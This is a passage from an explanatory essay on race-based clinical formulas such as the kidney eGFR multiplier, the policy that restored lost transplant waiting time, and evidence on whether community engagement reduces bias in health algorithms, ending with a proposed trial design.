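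The developers of these equations made an effort to include Black people. Many experts saw the 1999 equation as progress for equity because it included Black patients and women, whereas a 1976 equation had used data from 249 Canadian men of unstated race. But the multiplier substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of Black people living in Europe, and the equations performed poorly in studies in South Africa and Ghana.

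Patients could not easily notice the problem. Craig Merritt, whose story opens The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025), spent three years on dialysis without knowing that a formula had made it harder for Black patients to join the kidney transplant list. Jazmin Evans told the same reporter that some of the people affected "will probably never know this happened to them".

### Who got the race term removed

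Scientists, campaigners and patients all contributed to the change. According to *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice*, support for removing race from such formulas grew out of campaigns by communities and clinicians at many institutions. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology (ASN) set up a joint task force to consider the question.

ASN (2021) reports that the task force worked for ten months, identified 26 ways of estimating kidney function and narrowed them to five. Titus reports in a magazine for pathologists that it held more than 40 sessions and heard 97 experts in 16 of them. It also took testimony from 450 other people, including students, clinicians, scientists, patients and patients' relatives, so patients' influence is hard to estimate.

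Scientists designed the replacement equation. The task force based its recommendations on the work of a separate research group, some of whose members also sat on the task force. Patients could describe how a late referral had affected them, but determining a new equation's accuracy required measurements of kidney function in thousands of people.

The campaigns probably mattered most for timing. The multiplier had been in use for two decades, and studies abroad had already cast doubt on it, but specialists might have kept it longer if nobody had campaigned. The task force might well have recommended the same equation without patient testimony, though perhaps it would have been less convinced that the change was urgent.

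CERCA, a coalition of health systems in New York City, chose three race-adjusted formulas as priorities. In the first two years, the seven participating systems dropped the race adjustment from one of the three. The coalition lists the launch of community advisory boards among its successes in the same period, so its campaign began before the boards existed. Progress elsewhere is uneven. The Markup reports that 42 risk calculators still used race or ethnicity in some way as of March 2025.

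Critics say removing the race term also had a downside. Williams (2023) argues in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* that the old formula gave Black and other patients the same treatment at the same measured level of kidney function. He cites a projection that the new formula would remove the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million white and other non-Black adults. Some of them may have been healthy all along, but others could miss helpful treatment.

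This is a real trade-off, and a panel made up only of Black patients would be the wrong body to settle it. Were and colleagues describe the harm the kidney equation did, but also warn that simply removing race from a model can sometimes make things worse. But Williams relies on averages. A multiplier that is right for the average Black patient in an American study can be wrong for a particular patient, who cannot get back the years spent waiting.

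### Returning lost waiting time

In July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, barred hospitals from using race-based estimates of kidney function. In December its board voted unanimously to backdate the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old formula had held back. The backdating rule took effect on 5 January 2023, according to *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* by UNOS, the non-profit that was running the network under a federal contract.

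Researchers have since compared transplant rates by race before and after the rule, using records from January 2022 to June 2025, according to Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention*. More than 21,000 candidates gained an average of 1.7 years of waiting time. Among Black candidates, the rule was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings.

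The study of 181,314 candidates was quasi-experimental (HealthDay, 2026). Researchers compared groups over time instead of assigning people at random, so another change in those years could explain part of the result. Donated kidneys are scarce, so helping one group can leave fewer for others, but the researchers found no significant change in deceased-donor transplants among other candidates, according to ConsultantLive.

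OPTN's (2024) two-year review of the race-neutral rule found that the death rate on the waiting list had fallen for Black candidates. The rate had also fallen for every other group, so the rule probably does not explain most of the improvement.

A national average can also hide many people whom the repair missed. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients at one transplant centre who were eligible for a correction:

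| What happened | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 | 39.8% |
| Lacked the laboratory records needed | 104 | 38.1% |
| Already had a transplant | 26 | 9.5% |
| No longer on the list | 26 | 9.5% |
| Had died | 9 | 3.3% |

Those who got time back gained a median of 1.7 years, and one gained 21. But proving that the formula had delayed someone required old blood tests, which people who had seen a doctor less often were less likely to have. The correction therefore risked failing some of the patients with the worst access to care. Patients could have predicted this problem, and a panel might have asked for another form of proof. In June 2025, OPTN's board approved changes to the rule, which took effect that September (OPTN, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, 2025).

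The kidney case is the best evidence that correcting a biased formula can change what happens to patients, though the change required a binding national rule. It is much weaker evidence that engagement helps, because nobody can separate the effect of the patients' testimony from that of the scientists' and campaigners' work.

### When the tool is only part of the problem

A group may do badly because it has less insurance or fewer clinics, and a better AI model would not change either. Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues (2023) explored this in *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias*, using a computer simulation they built with members of the public.

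The project grew out of a conference on data and Black lives. From September 2019 to January 2020, three organisers held four video calls, and eight other people each joined at least one. These participants worked in fields such as education, public health and technology. The organisers did not ask about their race.

The organisers had planned to study how accurately an algorithm detects a disease, but on the first call participants asked them to look instead at how many people who develop the disease get effective treatment. The organisers later summed up the objection to their early versions as "Where are the people?" Participants also pointed out that missed cases and false alarms cause different harms, so the organisers separated them in the model.

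The finished simulation follows Black and white Americans with an unnamed disease over 20 years. People who have had good care trust medicine more and come back for screening, while a community remembers deaths that it blames on poor care, and trusts medicine less. In the simulation, Black Americans start with less trust, less insurance and less access to treatment. The researchers introduced each policy in the fifth year:

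- **More screening.** Raising the screening rate by 15% increased the proportion of Black Americans treated by only about 2%. Some of the extra people screened got a wrong all-clear, and their deaths held trust down.
- **Publicity for good experiences.** This did slightly better over 20 years, and over 40 years it raised the proportion of Black Americans treated by about 5%.
- **More training data.** Treatment rates rose for both groups, but the algorithm still worked better for white Americans.

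Under the training data policy, the algorithm was worse for Black Americans, but its developers would have thought it was better for them. A developer learns about a missed case only if the patient comes back and another doctor finds the disease, and in the simulation fewer Black patients came back.

Suppose a tool catches 80 of 100 sick white patients and 70 of 100 sick Black patients. If 15 of the 20 missed white patients return and get a diagnosis, the developer knows of 95 cases and believes the tool caught 84% of them. If only nine of the 30 missed Black patients return, the developer knows of 79 cases and believes the tool caught 89%. In the simulation, developers who stopped collecting data once a group's results looked good enough therefore stopped too early for Black patients. An auditor who relies on recorded diagnoses would make the same mistake. Someone who knows why their neighbours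 do not go back to the doctor could warn the auditor.

The small gains depend on the researchers' assumptions. They capped how good the algorithm could become and kept insurance and the supply of treatment fixed, which limited how much a better algorithm could help. They also assumed, based on the participants' experience, that people take twice as long to forget a death as a good outcome. The simulation shows how a better algorithm might fail to help, but not how often this happens. The participants did change the question the researchers asked, which did not happen in most of the workshops described earlier.

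### Evidence from health programmes

Researchers have studied engagement for much longer outside AI, and some of their trials are much stronger. Those trials tested programmes that people knowingly take part in, such as exercise classes or treatment for depression. A model that scores patients in the background works differently, so even a good result may not carry over to it.

In *The effectiveness of community engagement in public health interventions for disadvantaged groups* (2015), O'Mara-Eves and colleagues combined 131 studies of programmes that involved communities in some way. Effects on health behaviour averaged 0.33 standard deviations, so a typical participant did better than about 63% of the comparison group. Effects on health itself averaged 0.16 standard deviations, so a typical participant did better than about 56%. Participants also gained confidence and social support.

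These gains are worthwhile, but they are the effects of whole programmes. If residents helped design an exercise class and the comparison group had no class, the result reflects the exercise as well as the residents' involvement. O'Mara-Eves and colleagues also could not tell whether one model of engagement worked better than another. Because the studies concerned disadvantaged groups, they could show that those groups improved, but not that the gap between them and other groups narrowed.

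Community Partners in Care, a trial in Los Angeles, came much closer to isolating the effect of engagement. Wells, Jones and colleagues described its first results in 2013. About 90 programmes in two areas of the city took part, run by clinics, social services, churches and other organisations. All had access to the same materials for treating depression. The researchers randomly assigned some to get technical help individually and the others to meet over several months to plan together how their community would use the materials. The 1,018 clients in the study all had symptoms of depression, and most were Black or Latino.

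After six months, clients of the programmes that planned together had better mental health-related quality of life, were more active, had fewer risk factors for homelessness and spent less time in hospital for mental health problems. Since both groups had the same treatment materials, joint planning is the most likely explanation. But in *12-Month Outcomes of Community Engagement Versus Technical Assistance* (2014), Chung, Ong and colleagues found no consistent advantage after a year. The six-month result on quality of life also depended on statistical assumptions.

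This trial is the best single piece of evidence that engagement itself can help a disadvantaged group, but it suggests the benefit may be modest and short-lived. It lacked the white comparison group needed to show that a racial gap had narrowed. It also tested planning by organisations, whose staff have skills and contacts that a panel of patients may lack.

The most impressive results come from barbershops. *A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Blood-Pressure Reduction in Black Barbershops* (Victor, Lynch et al., 2018) enrolled 319 Black men with high blood pressure who were regular customers at 52 shops in the Los Angeles area. In some shops, barbers encouraged customers to meet a pharmacist who prescribed drugs in the shop. In the others, barbers encouraged customers to live more healthily and see a doctor.

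| After six months | Pharmacist in the shop | Barber's advice only |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) | 27.0 points | 9.3 points |
| Men with blood pressure below 130/80 | 63.6% | 11.7% |

Few blood pressure trials find an effect this large. But men in both groups had a barber they knew who talked to them about their health, and only one group also had a pharmacist who could prescribe on the spot. The trial shows that effective drugs reach more Black men when a health worker prescribes them at a place the men already visit. It doesn't show what the barbers added, because no group had a pharmacist without a barber.

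The barbershop trial may still be a useful guide for AI. A hospital that wants to reduce missed sepsis among Black patients might do more by adding a nurse to the emergency department than by holding another workshop about its AI alert. Patients could help decide where the nurse should go, much as the barbershop gave the pharmacist a place to work.

### A trial that could test the claim

A trial could copy the best feature of Community Partners in Care, which gave both groups the same materials. Programmes that offer extra help to the sickest patients would suit such a trial well, because the choice of what to predict makes a large difference in these programmes and researchers know how to measure who misses out.

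Suppose 60 health systems are about to build a model for such a programme. Each has the same software, the same budget and access to its own records. Researchers randomly assign 20 systems to each of these approaches:

- **Usual practice:** developers build the model as they normally would.
- **Audit:** statisticians also check the model for each racial group and recommend changes.
- **Audit and panel:** the system has the same audit and a paid patient panel, which votes on what the model should predict and can delay its launch.

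The audit group is essential because checking the figures might be enough to make the systems with panels do better than usual practice. The results would show that engagement helped only if those systems also did better than the ones with an audit alone.

The main result would be the share of very ill patients in each racial group who get extra help within a year. Researchers would have to define "very ill" before the trial, using laboratory results and diagnoses, so that no model could influence the definition. They would also need to test a sample of patients who rarely see a doctor, or repeat the mistake in Kuhlberg and colleagues' simulation. They should publish the rate for every group as well as the gap between groups, since a tool can help everyone and still leave one group further behind.

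The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose that with an audit alone, 20% of very ill Black patients get help, and researchers want to detect a rise to 30%. If they could assign patients individually, they would need about 290 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. But the same model scores everyone in a health system, so patients in the same system tend to have similar outcomes. With 50 very ill Black patients per system and a moderate correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, each group would need about 1,000 patients, or 20 systems.

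Even that would be too small for some groups. A health system with 50 very ill Black patients might have two who are American Indian, and the trial could provide almost no evidence about American Indian patients. Tribal health systems could run a similar study, with their own governments deciding who sees the data.

Researchers should also record what happens at each step. Panels could write down their concerns before seeing the audit, so that researchers could count how many the auditors had missed. Researchers could then check how many concerns led to a change in the model, and how often doctors enrolled the patients it picked. If developers ignored panels' good points, panels would need more power. More power would not help much if doctors ignored the new scores after developers made the changes.

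Researchers now know that predicting cost can disadvantage Black patients, so they could not ethically let a system launch such a model to see what happens. All 60 systems would need a basic safety check first, which would make usual practice in the comparison better than it really is and leave less for the panels to improve.

Researchers could run a cheaper study first. They could ask 40 development teams to each build a model from the same de-identified records, and randomly assign half the teams to work with a patient panel from the start. The researchers would then compare the models' errors for each racial group on records no team had seen. This would take months instead of years and put no patient at risk. It could not show how doctors would use the models or whether anyone's health would improve, but if the panels made no difference to the models, there would be little reason to pay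 for the larger trial.
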